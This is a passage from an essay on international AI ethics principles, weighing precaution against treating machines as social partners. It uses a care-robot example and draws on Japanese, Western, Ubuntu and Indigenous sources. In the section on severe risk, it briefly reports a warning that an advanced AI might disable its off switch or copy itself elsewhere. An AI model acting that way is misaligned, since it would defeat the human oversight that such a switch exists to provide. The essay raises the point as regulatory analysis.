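The bluntest form is a prohibition. It resembles a rule that the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed, which excludes an option if there is any chance that its outcome will fall below a fixed minimum, regardless of the option's benefits. Small differences in wording can greatly change what a prohibition covers. In Clarke's collection, the British standards body says designers should not make robots "solely or primarily" to kill or harm humans. The Greens and their allies in the European Parliament omit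 "solely or primarily", so their version would also rule out a robot that has another main purpose but that its designers equipped to injure people.

### Arguments for starting with harm

People who disagree about the good life may still agree on what to avoid. One family may welcome a robot companion for their mother and another may find it sad that she needs one, but neither wants it to give her the wrong dose of medicine or pass her bank details to a thief. The Center for American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* similarly suggests that the United States and the EU could jointly lead in prohibiting the most harmful uses of AI despite their other differences. This is a hope about two long-standing partners, so it is only weak evidence of what a much larger group of countries could agree on.

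The ozone layer provides better evidence. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014) recounts that the United States banned CFC gases in aerosol cans in 1978, while Britain, France and Italy did little. In 1987, after a decade of disagreement, governments accepted a strict common rule in the Montreal Protocol, although the link between these gases and the hole over Antarctica was still speculative. By 1997 the United States and the EU had almost stopped using them. But governments had a single physical harm to prevent and a limited group of chemicals to replace, which made the problem easier than most questions about AI.

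Some harms also cannot be repaired. If the robot's maker loses control of its recordings, it can apologise and pay compensation, but it cannot make strangers forget what they have heard. A friendship that lapsed while the older woman was talking to her robot may not resume once the robot is gone.

Waiting is more dangerous when a technology spreads quickly. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that institutions have often failed to deal with exponential growth until it was too late. They cite the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that growth in solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year. Anything growing at that rate doubles in about three years. If companion robots spread as fast, a government that ordered a three-year trial before deciding would have about twice as many users to protect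 when the results came in.

Finally, countries that agree on minimum protections can still differ on other matters. They might all forbid robots from cheating people out of money but disagree over whether robots should comfort the lonely. However, countries can only add protections to the minimum, not remove them, so the argument works best when the minimum is low enough that even countries wanting fewer protections would have chosen it anyway.

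### Objections and replies

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle as sensible. He objects to stronger versions because inaction also carries risks, so a rule against risk can forbid both acting and not acting.

The invented example can show when this happens. Suppose a user in Country X values the robot's companionship as much as one hour of human company a week. If the robot is withdrawn, she is certain to lose the equivalent of that hour, but the loss is below X's threshold of two hours, so X's rule permits the withdrawal. In Country Y, where carers are scarce, suppose the robot is worth 2.4 hours. If Y borrowed X's thresholds, the rule would require Y to withdraw the robot because of the 40 per cent chance of losing four hours, but would also forbid the withdrawal because the user would certainly lose 2.4 hours. Wiener and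 Rogers notice this contradiction in the strongest version of the principle, which would require anyone proposing a precaution to prove first that it was safe.

Steel's requirement of consistency is a good reply. Y must find a precaution that passes its own test, such as a limit on daily use that deprives users of only half an hour of company. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, similarly argue that the principle need not be absolutist if those applying it specify how much scientific evidence it requires. These replies remove the contradiction but make the principle less simple, because officials now have to estimate the harms of a precaution as well as the harms it is meant to prevent.

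Another objection is that people in different cultures count different things as harm. Turner and Hartzell, in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, complain that the Wingspread statement does not explain what counts as a threat of harm or who must bear the cost of precaution. That gap matters more in an international text than in a national one. Some Western philosophers whom Jecker and Nakazawa discuss think that a robot can offer only a false appearance of friendship, and on that view the older woman's fondness for her robot is already a harm. Someone who sees nothing false in the friendship might instead see harm in the company's decision to stop supporting the robot.

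Drafters can respond by limiting the shared list to harms that hardly anyone disputes, such as death, injury and fraud, and leaving attachment to national law. They could also adopt Wingspread's requirement for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected, so that the older woman would have a say in whether her attachment counted as damage. Limiting the list leaves out some of the questions on which countries most want guidance, but a single text was never likely to settle those.

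Precaution may also harm some societies more than others. Jecker and Nakazawa point out that Japan has the world's oldest population, and its government hopes that robots will relieve a shortage of workers and free women from unpaid care. Delaying the use of such robots does more harm there than in a country with plenty of young carers.

Let *p* be the probability of harm, *H* its size, and *B* the benefit that users lose if the government withdraws the robot. On average, withdrawal does more good than harm when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, which means *p* must be greater than *B* ÷ *H*. This threshold is 1 ÷ 4, or 25 per cent, for Country X and 2.4 ÷ 4, or 60 per cent, for Country Y, which are the values of E that the two countries chose. Their officials might agree entirely about the worth of human company and still reach opposite decisions, only because one country has more carers. A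 negotiator who saw only the decisions could mistake a shortage of carers for a cultural difference.

The Rio Declaration partly meets this objection, since it asks states to apply precaution "according to their capabilities" and mentions only cost-effective measures. Poverty also does not always favour a higher threshold. A poor country may have fewer inspectors and courts to put things right after an accident, which makes *H* larger and lowers the threshold.

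Jecker and Nakazawa object that a list of dangers doesn't establish what AI is for. In their scheme, each precautionary value guards against a matching harm, as transparency does against deception and fairness does against bias. A government could honour all these values and still not know whether to pay for care robots. Supporters of precaution can answer that a set of principles can include other aims too. The European Parliament's 2016 principles combine precaution with a demand that homecare robots be affordable. That is a sensible way to write principles, but it supports Jecker and Nakazawa's objection, because the demand for affordable robots does not come from precaution.

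### Is precaution Western?

Jecker and Nakazawa associate precaution with both Europe and North America, but writers on regulation usually contrast the two, saying that Europeans regulate before harm appears and Americans wait for evidence. Rajan (2025) repeats a German businessman's version of this contrast, in which European regulators are too scared of downside risks. Rajan thinks neither side gets the balance right on AI, and that the world may be best served if they keep pulling in different directions. If so, an international text should not try to set E and S for everyone.

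Wiener and Rogers tested the familiar account that Europe is more precautionary than the United States and found it largely wrong. Beef is their main example. The EU banned cattle growth hormones that American regulators had approved, but the United States was stricter about mad cow disease. According to Fabry and Garbasso, its regulators turned away blood donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although no study had shown that blood could transmit the human form of the disease. They called the rule a "precautionary measure".

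In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) compiled a list of 2,878 risks and drew 100 at random, because famous cases can mislead in either direction. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they judged which side regulated each risk more strictly, scoring +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States and 0 for a tie. Weighted by their confidence in each judgement, the scores averaged 0.04, which could easily be chance. Fabry and Garbasso report that the United States was more precautionary on 36 risks and Europe on 31, with 21 ties and 12 that the researchers could not score.

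Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. The political scientist David Vogel argues that the two changed places, but Rose-Ackerman (2017), in *Precaution, Proportionality, and Cost/Benefit Analysis*, contrasts his claim with the mixed results of Wiener's group. In Hammitt and colleagues' figures, the shift is small, equivalent to three to six risks in every hundred switching sides.

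The study has limits that matter for AI. It weights every risk equally, so snowmobiles count as much as air pollution, and it compares written rules but not their enforcement. It also has no score for 12 risks, including "social/ethical/cultural impacts of technology", the entry closest to AI principles.

It also leaves out Asia, so although it can undermine the idea of a single Western attitude, it can't show whether the West is more cautious than Japan. Wiener and Rogers say that Europe and the United States are probably both highly precautionary compared with most of the world, but they offer no data for other countries. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2017 guidelines, which Clarke reprints, impose precautionary duties on members, who must keep AI under control and warn all of society if they identify a potential danger.

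Newer research on AI law is divided. *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* reports a profound divergence between the EU's AI Act and recent American executive orders, based on a computer analysis of their wording. But an executive order mainly instructs federal agencies, while the Act regulates companies, so some divergence in wording was inevitable. Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style*, also considered the laws of American states. They agree that the EU tries to anticipate risks while American lawmakers wait until specific risks are clearly present. Yet they judge the American approach more stringent in practice, because authorities can enforce it more easily.

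European caution can also change. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act before the law was fully in force, and The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that commentators saw American pressure behind the decision. Cultural values do not change that quickly, so the label "Western" is a poor guide for drafters. They would learn more by asking a delegation which risk it has in mind and what drawbacks precaution would have at home.

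### Does severe AI risk strengthen the case?

Much of the recent argument about precaution concerns harms far larger than those to a lonely user. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Experts disagree about whether that threat is real, but Druzin and colleagues hold that the precautionary principle applies despite such disagreement. They argue that the principle has grown from a rule of environmental law into a general principle of international law, and that together with the human right to life it creates a duty to regulate. They add that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention directly addresses the risk of extinction.

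The legal claim is the weakest part of the argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope, and the United States insisted on qualifying it in the 1992 climate treaty. The Rio wording removes an excuse for inaction, but establishing an obligation to act requires a further argument.

The moral case is stronger and does not depend on the law. In the earlier arithmetic, action is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds *B* ÷ *H*. If the harm is a thousand times larger than the benefit lost, a probability of just over 0.1 per cent is enough. But anyone could then justify any restriction by describing a big enough disaster.

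The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a way to limit this. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he would let decision-makers choose the option with the least bad worst case only under four conditions:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject have unacceptable outcomes.
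4. The threats are realistic.

The care robot fails this test because its worst likely outcomes are bearable and relief from loneliness is a gain people care about a great deal. Extinction clearly satisfies the third condition and probably satisfies the first, so the dispute is about the other two.

In 2024, the industry group Chamber of Progress dismissed a Californian AI safety bill as forcing developers into "speculative fiction". Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. AI systems in 2026 are far more capable than those either side was considering, which makes the group's dismissal harder to defend.

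Noema's *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution* contains a warning that precaution can itself be "literally fatal" and that strict rules could leave Europe more reliant on American and Chinese platforms. The worry about reliance is an argument against Europe acting alone, but a much weaker one against a rule that the American and Chinese governments also accept.

The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that risk frameworks derived from the principle suit older AI better than large language models, and favors rules for specific applications. This approach seems right for care robots, since a regulator can study one product in one setting, but it is less convincing for a loss of control over a general-purpose system, which would not be confined to one application.

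Severe risk is therefore a better reason for a separate clause on catastrophe, with a low threshold for evidence, than for caution throughout a text. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols has proposed a principle that is likewise restricted to catastrophic threats. A separate clause would also require less of countries with different values. Druzin and colleagues distinguish keeping control of an AI system from giving it the right goals, and note that people disagree about what their values should be. Governments can require an off switch without agreeing on values. However, Druzin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced system might disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere before anyone used it.

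## Treating machines as social partners

Many people already want company from machines, which a list of precautions does not cover. Writers who want international principles to accommodate this wish describe machines as "partners", "companions" and "members of society". People can use these terms to make three different claims, and much of the confusion about Japan comes from conflating them.

The behaviour claim is that people relate to machines as partners. The value claim is that these relationships can be good, so ethics should cover them as well as the harms. The status claim is that society or the law should recognise machines as more than property.

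A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. Turkle, whom Jecker and Nakazawa quote, thinks that people turn to machines for company and that doing so changes them for the worse. The owner of a robot dog may love it without wanting it to have rights. Someone else might favour legal personality for robots only because it would simplify insurance. Companies already have legal personality, though people don't want them as friends.

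### People who already treat machines as partners

The claim about behaviour is the easiest to support, and some of the best evidence comes from the West. Jecker and Nakazawa describe American soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq who worked with bomb-disposal robots called Packbots. The soldiers reportedly gave the robots medals and promotions, and held funerals for those beyond repair. One soldier ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a Packbot.

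In 1999, Sony released a robot dog in Japan called AIBO, from a word meaning "pal" or "partner". When the company stopped making replacement parts in 2014, owners turned to a repair firm called A-FUN. The firm used the dogs it could not fix as "organ donors" for others, and held funerals for the donors at a 450-year-old Buddhist temple.

Researchers call the underlying habit anthropomorphism, which Weng and Pagallo (2024) describe as an observed human tendency to assign human traits to technology. Stories about soldiers and robot dogs do not show how common strong attachment is, let alone that it is good. An army would have good reason to stop its soldiers from risking their lives for a machine, even if the impulse is natural.

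### What the Japanese documents claim

The best-known claim about AI's social status in a set of AI principles is Article 9 of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's *Ethical Guidelines*, which the association of researchers approved in 2017. The first eight articles set out duties for the association's human members. Under Article 9, AI must follow the same policies "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society".

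This sets a condition for AI systems to belong to society. It does not imply that any system already belongs, or that society must admit one that behaves well. The condition is demanding. Article 3 requires respect for other people's privacy, and Article 6 forbids false or unclear claims and requires honesty about a system's limits. A care robot that passed its owner's secrets to the manufacturer, or told her that it had missed her, would probably not meet it. Other duties are hard to apply to AI systems. Article 5 makes members responsible for keeping AI under control, and it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to do that "in the same manner" as a researcher.

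The society's ethics committee weakened the article further in a commentary, which explains that Article 9 is meant to start a discussion, for example about what being a member of society means (Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2017). The committee expected the idea to appeal to a Japanese public that had grown up with Astro Boy, a cartoon robot boy, and Doraemon, a robot cat. But its example of people considering legal personhood for robots came from the European Union, so the most radical version of the status claim was at least as European as Japanese in 2017.

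The committee also had no immediate plans to check research or manuscripts against the guidelines. It approvingly quoted a professor who said the important thing was to let the public know that AI researchers "are not mad scientists". A foreign drafter who cited Article 9 as Japan's considered view of machines would give it far more weight than its writers did.

Government plans mostly make the value claim. Society 5.0, the blueprint in which households use robots "as family members", presents robots as an answer to ageing and a shortage of carers. The Moonshot programme, a government-funded set of long-range research goals, continues this idea. *Moonshot Goal 3*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, sets a 2050 target of developing robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people. The target for 2030 is robots that behave well "under certain conditions" and that over 90 per cent of people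 feel comfortable with.

In the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Goal 3*, a short description of life in 2050, everyone has a "partner AI robot" that minds children, does housework and helps with nursing care. The agency compares owning one to having a smartphone today. It uses "partner" to describe the job a product does for its owner, and does not propose giving the product any standing of its own.

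The 90 per cent target deserves some suspicion. Comfort is easy to measure, but people can feel comfortable with a robot that does them no good, and designers could reach the target by making robots more charming instead of more useful. The programme's robots are also less sociable than its language suggests. AIREC, a humanoid that BINUS University's *Japan Develops AI-Powered “Moonshot” Robot for Future Elderly Care* (2026) describes as one of the main results so far, helps with hygiene and moving about. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world* reports that in December 2025 the programme prioritised general-purpose humanoids that can adapt to places built for people.

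Jecker and Nakazawa use the Moonshot goals to make concrete the six positive values they associate with Japan. Some of the matches work well, such as their reading of solidarity as including robots in valued relationships and a good society, which sums up the value claim. Others are weak, such as their listing of a quantum computer under sustainability. Much of the programme is ordinary industrial research that any rich country might fund without holding a particular view of machines.

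A more serious complication is that the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* describes AI as a tool, even though it is supposed to guide the country towards Society 5.0. It opposes a society in which people depend too much on AI. It says that people must judge and decide for themselves how to use AI, and that those who develop, supply and use it should be responsible for the consequences.

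The warning about dependence appears under dignity, one of the three values behind the Social Principles. Jecker and Nakazawa treat dignity as a positive value, but here the Japanese government uses it to urge caution. The other two values (diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) better fit Jecker and Nakazawa's account of Japanese optimism.

Japan can plan for robots in the family and warn against dependence on AI without contradicting itself, because officials who run a research programme have to describe a future worth funding, while officials who write principles have to settle who is accountable when something goes wrong. But a negotiator who had read only Society 5.0 would expect Japan to argue for robot companions, whereas one who had read only the Social Principles would expect Japan to take roughly the same position as Germany.

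### Gal's spectrum from tool to partner

Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, deals with this mixture by placing South Korea, China and Japan on a spectrum from tool to partner. She bases each placement on policy, academic thought, local practices and popular culture. Heath's (2020) summary of the chapter, which has the same title, explains Gal's reasons in some detail.

South Korea is at the tool end because its policymakers put humans clearly above machines. In 2018, a government agency issued guidelines calling on developers to avoid AI and robots with "antisocial" characteristics. That year, after protests about its part in developing autonomous weapons, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology issued a code requiring AI to follow people's explicit and implicit intentions. If several people are involved, the AI should follow whoever has the highest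 priority or the closest relationship. Gal worries that this could reinforce existing power. A care robot under that code might have to decide whether an older woman's wishes or her eldest son's came first. South Korean television dramas, by contrast, cast robots as relatives, friends and lovers.

China is harder to place. It is in the middle in the version of Gal's abstract reprinted by Finadium's *Perspectives and approaches in AI ethics*, while Heath puts it nearer the tool end with South Korea. Official guidelines were moving towards treating AI as a tool. But a set of "harmonious" AI principles led by the scientist Yi Zeng includes privacy for AI, and Hanniman Huang has proposed regarding AI and robots as a new species that should eventually join human society, which would give them a fuller status than anything in the Japanese guidelines. In popular culture, a robot monk called Xian'er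 had over a million followers on social media, and many of the 660 million users of the chatbot XiaoIce saw it as a friend or a love interest.

Gal places Japan at the partner end because of its academic thought, local practices and popular culture, even though Japanese policy was moving towards the tool end to match international discussion. Her examples include Pepper, a talking humanoid robot that has served as a Buddhist priest and that SoftBank has marketed as a friend, a sibling and a potential love interest.

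In all three countries, governments lean towards treating machines as tools, while interest in treating them as partners comes from the public. This is the most useful finding for drafters because officials conduct international negotiations, so even a Japanese delegation is likely to see machines as tools.

The spectrum is less useful, because a single line cannot represent three claims. Japan seems to rank high on behaviour and low on legal status, so its place on the line depends on how much weight Gal gives cartoons relative to policy papers. Similar weighting may explain why China appears in two places.

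### Buddhist and Shinto views of machines

Some writers trace Japanese warmth towards robots to religion. Jecker and Nakazawa quote the roboticist Mori, who argues from the Buddhist idea of buddha-nature, roughly the potential for enlightenment that all beings share. He reasons that since dogs, insects and bacteria have it, the machines he and his colleagues make must have it too. On this view, people who recognise in a robot the same nature they find in themselves can live in harmony with it.

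In Shinto, a body of Japanese ritual and belief, gods dwell in mountains, rice paddies and great trees, and in everyday objects such as sewing needles. Writers who extend this idea to modern technology call it "techno-animism".

These ideas give people a reason to treat machines with respect, but little reason to treat robots as companions, because they apply to other things as much as to robots. If bacteria have buddha-nature and needles have gods, people have no more reason to treat a care robot as a partner than a kettle.

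They also do not obviously support the status claim. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on *rinri*, the Japanese study of harmony in human relationships, explains that the spiritual bond is a relation between a tool and its owner that begins with the first use and does not mean that the tool has a point of view. In 2005, the company Tmsuk took one of its robots to a shrine to pray for the robot's success. Jecker and Nakazawa themselves note that many Japanese people consider themselves non-religious and that religion in Japan is more about ritual than doctrine. A family could therefore hold a funeral for a robot dog without believing that it had a soul.

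### Ubuntu robots and machines as kin

Philosophers who defend the status claim usually have to explain what gives something moral standing, or makes it matter for its own sake. The usual answers name a property, such as consciousness or the ability to feel pain. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) criticises this "standard" approach and looks instead at relations and the conditions under which people come to grant moral standing.

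Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy whose name roughly means "humanness", also starts from relations, holding that people become fully human through other people. In *The Ubuntu Robot*, Coeckelbergh (2022) explores what it would take to create a robot in this spirit and argues that robots can help people reflect on their own culture and talk with others about theirs. This is closer to the value claim, since a robot could do all of this without having any standing itself.

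Jecker, Atiure and Ajei (2022) go further in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, applying Ubuntu to Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. They argue that she has moral standing because of her relationships and her "pro-social virtues", roughly her disposition to act for others' good. Klara is an easy case, however, because she narrates the novel, so readers know that she has thoughts and hopes. Nobody can check this in a real robot.

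If a robot's moral standing comes from its relations, it also seems to depend on luck, since a robot whose owner loves it would matter morally while an identical one in a warehouse would not. Worse, a manufacturer could gain standing for its product by making it charming. The requirement of pro-social virtue partly answers this objection, because a robot that charms its owner into buying things is not acting for the owner's good. But someone would then have to judge whether a robot's kindness was a virtue or a sales technique, and the two can look the same.

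In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to propose that people take AI into their "circle of relationships" as kin, not as tools or slaves. The Plains Cree language divides everything into animate and inanimate, in ways an outsider would not predict. A record player is animate but a radio is not, and certain toys become animate while a child is playing with them. When Pechawis, the Cree member of the group, asked the language keeper Keith Goulet whether Cree people would accept AI as kin, Goulet began with how to address it. A younger AI would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. Goulet would accept an AI into his own circle "with a proviso", and gave the example that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from a baby grandchild.

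Kinship in this sense places duties on people. The Hawaiian part of the essay objects that AI at present only increases the power and wealth of its developers, and that a relative or neighbour should not be treated this way. Lewis and colleagues also reject the idea that human flourishing should come first. They therefore disagree with the "human-centric" principles of the Japanese government, and with Jecker and Nakazawa, who see flourishing human lives as the main point of the positive values. Adding Japanese optimism to Western caution would still leave out the essay's view.

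The essay cautions that it does not speak for any community or show what Indigenous peoples think, and the later *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops Position Paper* adds that there is no single Indigenous perspective. When Pechawis raised the idea at a dinner in early 2018, his mostly Native friends were largely against it, some vehemently. One later explained by email that companies had already advanced AI as an exploitative technology. Pechawis considered this worry valid but still thinks of machines as kin.

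The table shows which claim each of these sources mainly makes.

| Source | Main claim | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and Pagallo | Behaviour | Applies to people in general |
| Gal | Behaviour | Policy in all three countries leans towards tools |
| Jecker and Nakazawa | Value | Caution should balance optimism |
| Japan Science and Technology Agency | Value | The partner is a product, like a smartphone |
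| Japan's Cabinet Office, Social Principles | None | AI is a tool and people answer for it |
| Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence | Status | A condition, meant to start discussion |
| Jecker and colleagues | Status | Moral standing, argued from fiction |
| Lewis and colleagues | Value and status | The writers speak for no community |

### What speaks for the approach

The best argument for the value claim is that it protects things people care about that precaution tends to miss. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, suffered a loss when the company stopped making parts. To spare owners such grief, a precautionary drafter could treat their attachment as the problem and tell companies to discourage it. A drafter who valued the attachment would have the same aim, but would ask the company for long notice, spare parts, or permission for others to do repairs, so that owners could keep their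 dogs.

Another reason is that rules for companion robots will work badly if their writers assume that people treat the machines as they would a wristwatch. This argument depends only on how people behave, so even someone who dislikes robot companions could accept it.

Supporters also argue that the approach lets more traditions shape international texts. In *Ethical Risks of Intelligent Dialogue Systems*, Ichikawa (2022) examined European AI rules from the standpoint of people who develop and use conversational systems. Ichikawa concluded that the ethical risks come partly from cultural differences over how humans and machines should relate, not only from shared concerns such as privacy and discrimination. An international body that copied European wording might therefore also adopt a European view of machines.

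This is a good reason to include more people in drafting, but not to expect them to agree. South Korean officials and Pechawis's dinner guests belong to traditions that a wider process would include, and they were wary of machine partners. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (2025) connects the contrast between an East that loves robots and a West that fears them with techno-Orientalism, the Western habit of imagining Asia as a high-tech future. It mentions *Blade Runner* as a film that both reflected and shaped American visions of Japan. Jecker and Nakazawa use the same film as an example of Western fear of robots. Drafters who describe Japan as a robot-loving nation may have taken part of that idea from films.

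### One-sided friendship

Many Western philosophers think a machine cannot be a partner in anything. Sparrow, quoted by Jecker and Nakazawa, writes that robots "can contribute nothing to the relationships that people form with them". In Sparrow's view, the appropriate emotions towards a robot are those one might have towards a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) takes a similar view in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. He writes that AI systems have no body, do not experience joy or pain, and do not know from within what love or friendship means. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE, he grants that artificial empathy and friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful", but says they can create "the illusion of a relationship with a real personal subject" for less discerning users.

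This objection combines a complaint about false belief with a complaint about emptiness, and they need different replies. False belief is a problem only for people who hold it. Owners who let a repair firm take their robot dogs apart to fix others knew the dogs were machines. The complaint is serious when the user has dementia or is a small child, or when the robot encourages the mistake by claiming to have feelings. The remedy is honest design, and the Japanese researchers' Article 6 already supports this. If a robot had to follow that article, it could still keep people company, but it could not claim to feel lonely.

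Being honest with users that they are talking to a machine does not answer the complaint that the relationship is empty, because there is still nobody there. *Social Robots and Society* reports that some researchers consider it a mistake to treat robots in human terms, while others, including some who build social robots, believe it can be useful or fitting. According to the paper, whether robots deserve moral consideration depends partly on whether one looks at a robot's properties or at how people relate to it.

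A relational account of friendship seems too generous if it counts only what friends do together, since a robot can do its share of that. If the older woman found out that a human visitor had only pretended to be fond of her for money, she would feel cheated, however pleasant the afternoons had been, because the visitor's concern was part of what she valued.

It is better to give up the word "friendship" and keep the claim that a robot's company has value. People take comfort in a diary, a familiar voice on the radio or a photograph of a dead husband, and hardly anyone calls that a deception or tells them to stop. A robot's company may be valuable in the same way without being as valuable as a friend's.

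This reply doesn't answer Turkle's complaint, because she fears that machines become "substitutes" for meeting face to face. Aleteia's *Pope Leo calls for human centered AI in medicine* (2025) reports a related warning that people who deal with machines as "interlocutors" risk losing sight of real human faces. But a care service could count visits and phone calls before and after a robot arrives to find out whether it replaces human company or only fills empty hours.

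### Who answers for a partner

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV addressed AI scientists at the Vatican, at an event that the Pontifical Academy for Life organised with the Future of Life Institute. In his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he described machines as tools and not persons, and criticised proposals to give them rights or legal personality. He warned that doing so could hide the people responsible, so that anyone harmed would face only "a faceless entity" (English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

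An invented case shows how that could happen. Suppose the care robot has legal personality and advises the older woman to stop taking her heart medicine. She falls ill, sues the robot, and a court awards her €100,000. A robot owns only what the law gives it, in this case a mandatory fund of €20,000. If she cannot also sue the manufacturer, she is left €80,000 short. Manufacturers would have a motive to support legal personality for robots on these terms.

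The law could avoid the gap by requiring insurance for the full amount or by keeping the manufacturer liable. Companies are legal persons too, and courts have long dealt with ones that cannot pay. But if the manufacturer or its insurer pays for everything, the robot's legal personality does not seem to add anything for the woman.

Moral standing differs from legal personality because a government can protect something from mistreatment and still hold people responsible for the harm it does. Many countries punish cruelty to dogs and also make owners pay when their dogs bite, and a government could treat certain robots the same way. The Pope's argument is therefore strong against legal personality but weak against the other forms of the status claim, which need separate arguments. It also has little bearing on the value claim.

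His position is also closer to the Japanese government's than the usual contrast between East and West suggests. Japan's Cabinet Office likewise calls AI a tool and assigns responsibility to people. Even Pechawis, who wants to treat machines as kin, fears powerful AI systems that work for governments and corporations and have "even less public accountability" than their creators.

### Who profits from attachment

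A customer who loves a product has little power to bargain over it. The maker of the older woman's robot could raise the monthly fee once she was used to its company, or have the robot recommend things for her to buy. Renzullo (2019), in *Anthropomorphized AI as Capitalist Agents*, argues more generally that human-like design serves commercial interests and that users pay for the familiarity.

The kind of partner companies sell is also a concern. Microsoft modelled XiaoIce on a teenage girl, and a Japanese company sells Gatebox, a hologram of a young woman who acts as a home assistant and virtual wife. Gal treats such products as examples of female objectification. If the machine partners on sale are mostly young, female and obedient, officials who accept the value claim should ask what users learn to expect from real women.

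Supporters can reply that if a relationship with a machine can matter, that is a reason to restrain sellers. A company that ends the relationship without notice, or charges more because it matters to the customer, would then wrong the customer in a way that does not arise with a wristwatch. This reply is sound, but it depends on governments accepting the restraints along with the robots, because a principle that supported companionship without restraining sellers would mostly benefit the sellers.

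Promotion by companies and the state may also have produced some of the culture that supporters appeal to. Jecker and Nakazawa report that Toyota modelled a companion robot on Astro Boy, Sony introduced one of its robots in an episode of an Astro Boy series, and Honda promoted rentals of its humanoid on the character's "birthday". They call this a deliberate attempt to promote a positive story about robots. The government also has a financial interest. Its growth council named AI robots a key product in March 2026, and Seisanzai Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026) reports a target of 20 trillion yen by 2040, about a third of what officials expect the market to be worth by then (60 trillion yen).

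*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* extends this criticism to the ethical principles themselves. The study draws on official documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviews with three experts who sat on the committees. It concludes that AI ethics in Japan has complemented the government's utopian vision of technology, while using progressive language to conceal a "deeply conservative approach" that reproduces inequality and discrimination. Three interviews are not many, but the criticism is plausible. For instance, officials hope that robots will free women from caring for relatives, a plan that can succeed without anyone asking why that work fell to women.

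This doesn't make Japanese robot owners' attachment insincere. The artist Osamu Tezuka created Astro Boy in 1951, half a century before Sony and Honda used him in their promotions. Tezuka drew on a Czech play and a German film about dangerous robots, but made the robot a friend instead. Most cultures contain a good deal of borrowing and salesmanship, and people come to love the results anyway. But the charge does undermine the use of culture as evidence in a negotiation. When a ministry says that its people welcome robots, other delegations have reason to ask whether that view comes from the public or from an industry.

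### The care robot under each claim

If the behaviour claim is right, the older woman may well grow fond of her robot regardless of the instructions. The care service should plan for this, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether her fondness is a good thing. It could check every few months whether she is seeing fewer people, and agree with the manufacturer on how much notice she will get before losing the robot.

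The value claim affects whether officials should offer the robot at all. In the earlier arithmetic, they should withdraw it when the probability of harm exceeds *B* ÷ *H*, the benefit that users lose divided by the size of the harm. If the robot provides only company, officials who think a machine's company is worth nothing will set *B* at zero. The threshold is then also zero, so any chance of harm justifies withdrawal. Officials in Country X counted the robot's company as a benefit and arrived at a threshold of 25 per cent. Disagreement over the value claim can therefore look like disagreement over how cautious to be.

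Accepting the value claim does not justify replacing her visitors with the robot. Suppose a carer visits five times a week, and the service cuts this to two because she has the robot. The robot's companionship would then have to make up for three lost visits, which is a much higher standard than being better than no company. Where carers are so scarce that nobody would have come anyway, as may happen in parts of Japan, it only has to be better than no company.

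The status claim would help her least. If the robot had moral standing, her wish to send it back might have to be weighed against its interest in staying. If it had a right to privacy, as the harmonious principles in China suggest for AI, it might be entitled to withhold records of her own conversations. Legal personality would let her sue the robot, but it would probably have no money to pay her. Duties on the manufacturer and the care service can give her everything she needs from the law, including confidentiality, honest answers and someone to compensate her. The case for status would have to rest on the robot's own interests, and it would be much stronger if there were good evidence that such a machine could suffer.

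## Hybrid frameworks that combine caution with partnership

A drafter may want to protect the older woman's secrets and also let her keep the robot. Jecker and Nakazawa try to do both by combining the five precautionary values and the six positive ones, which they also call aspirational, in a single list for international guidance.

| Value | Group | Harm to avoid or benefit to gain |
|---|---|---|
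| Transparency | Precautionary | Avoid deception and manipulative uses of data |
| Justice and fairness | Precautionary | Avoid bias, discrimination and harm to marginalised groups |
| Non-maleficence | Precautionary | Avoid physical and psychological harm |
| Responsibility | Precautionary | Avoid cases in which nobody is accountable |
| Privacy | Precautionary | Avoid intrusion and misuse of personal data |
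| Beneficence | Aspirational | Gain human flourishing and well-being |
| Freedom and autonomy | Aspirational | Gain freedom to pursue chosen activities |
| Trust | Aspirational | Gain good relationships between people and robots |
| Sustainability | Aspirational | Gain environmental protection and sustainable development |
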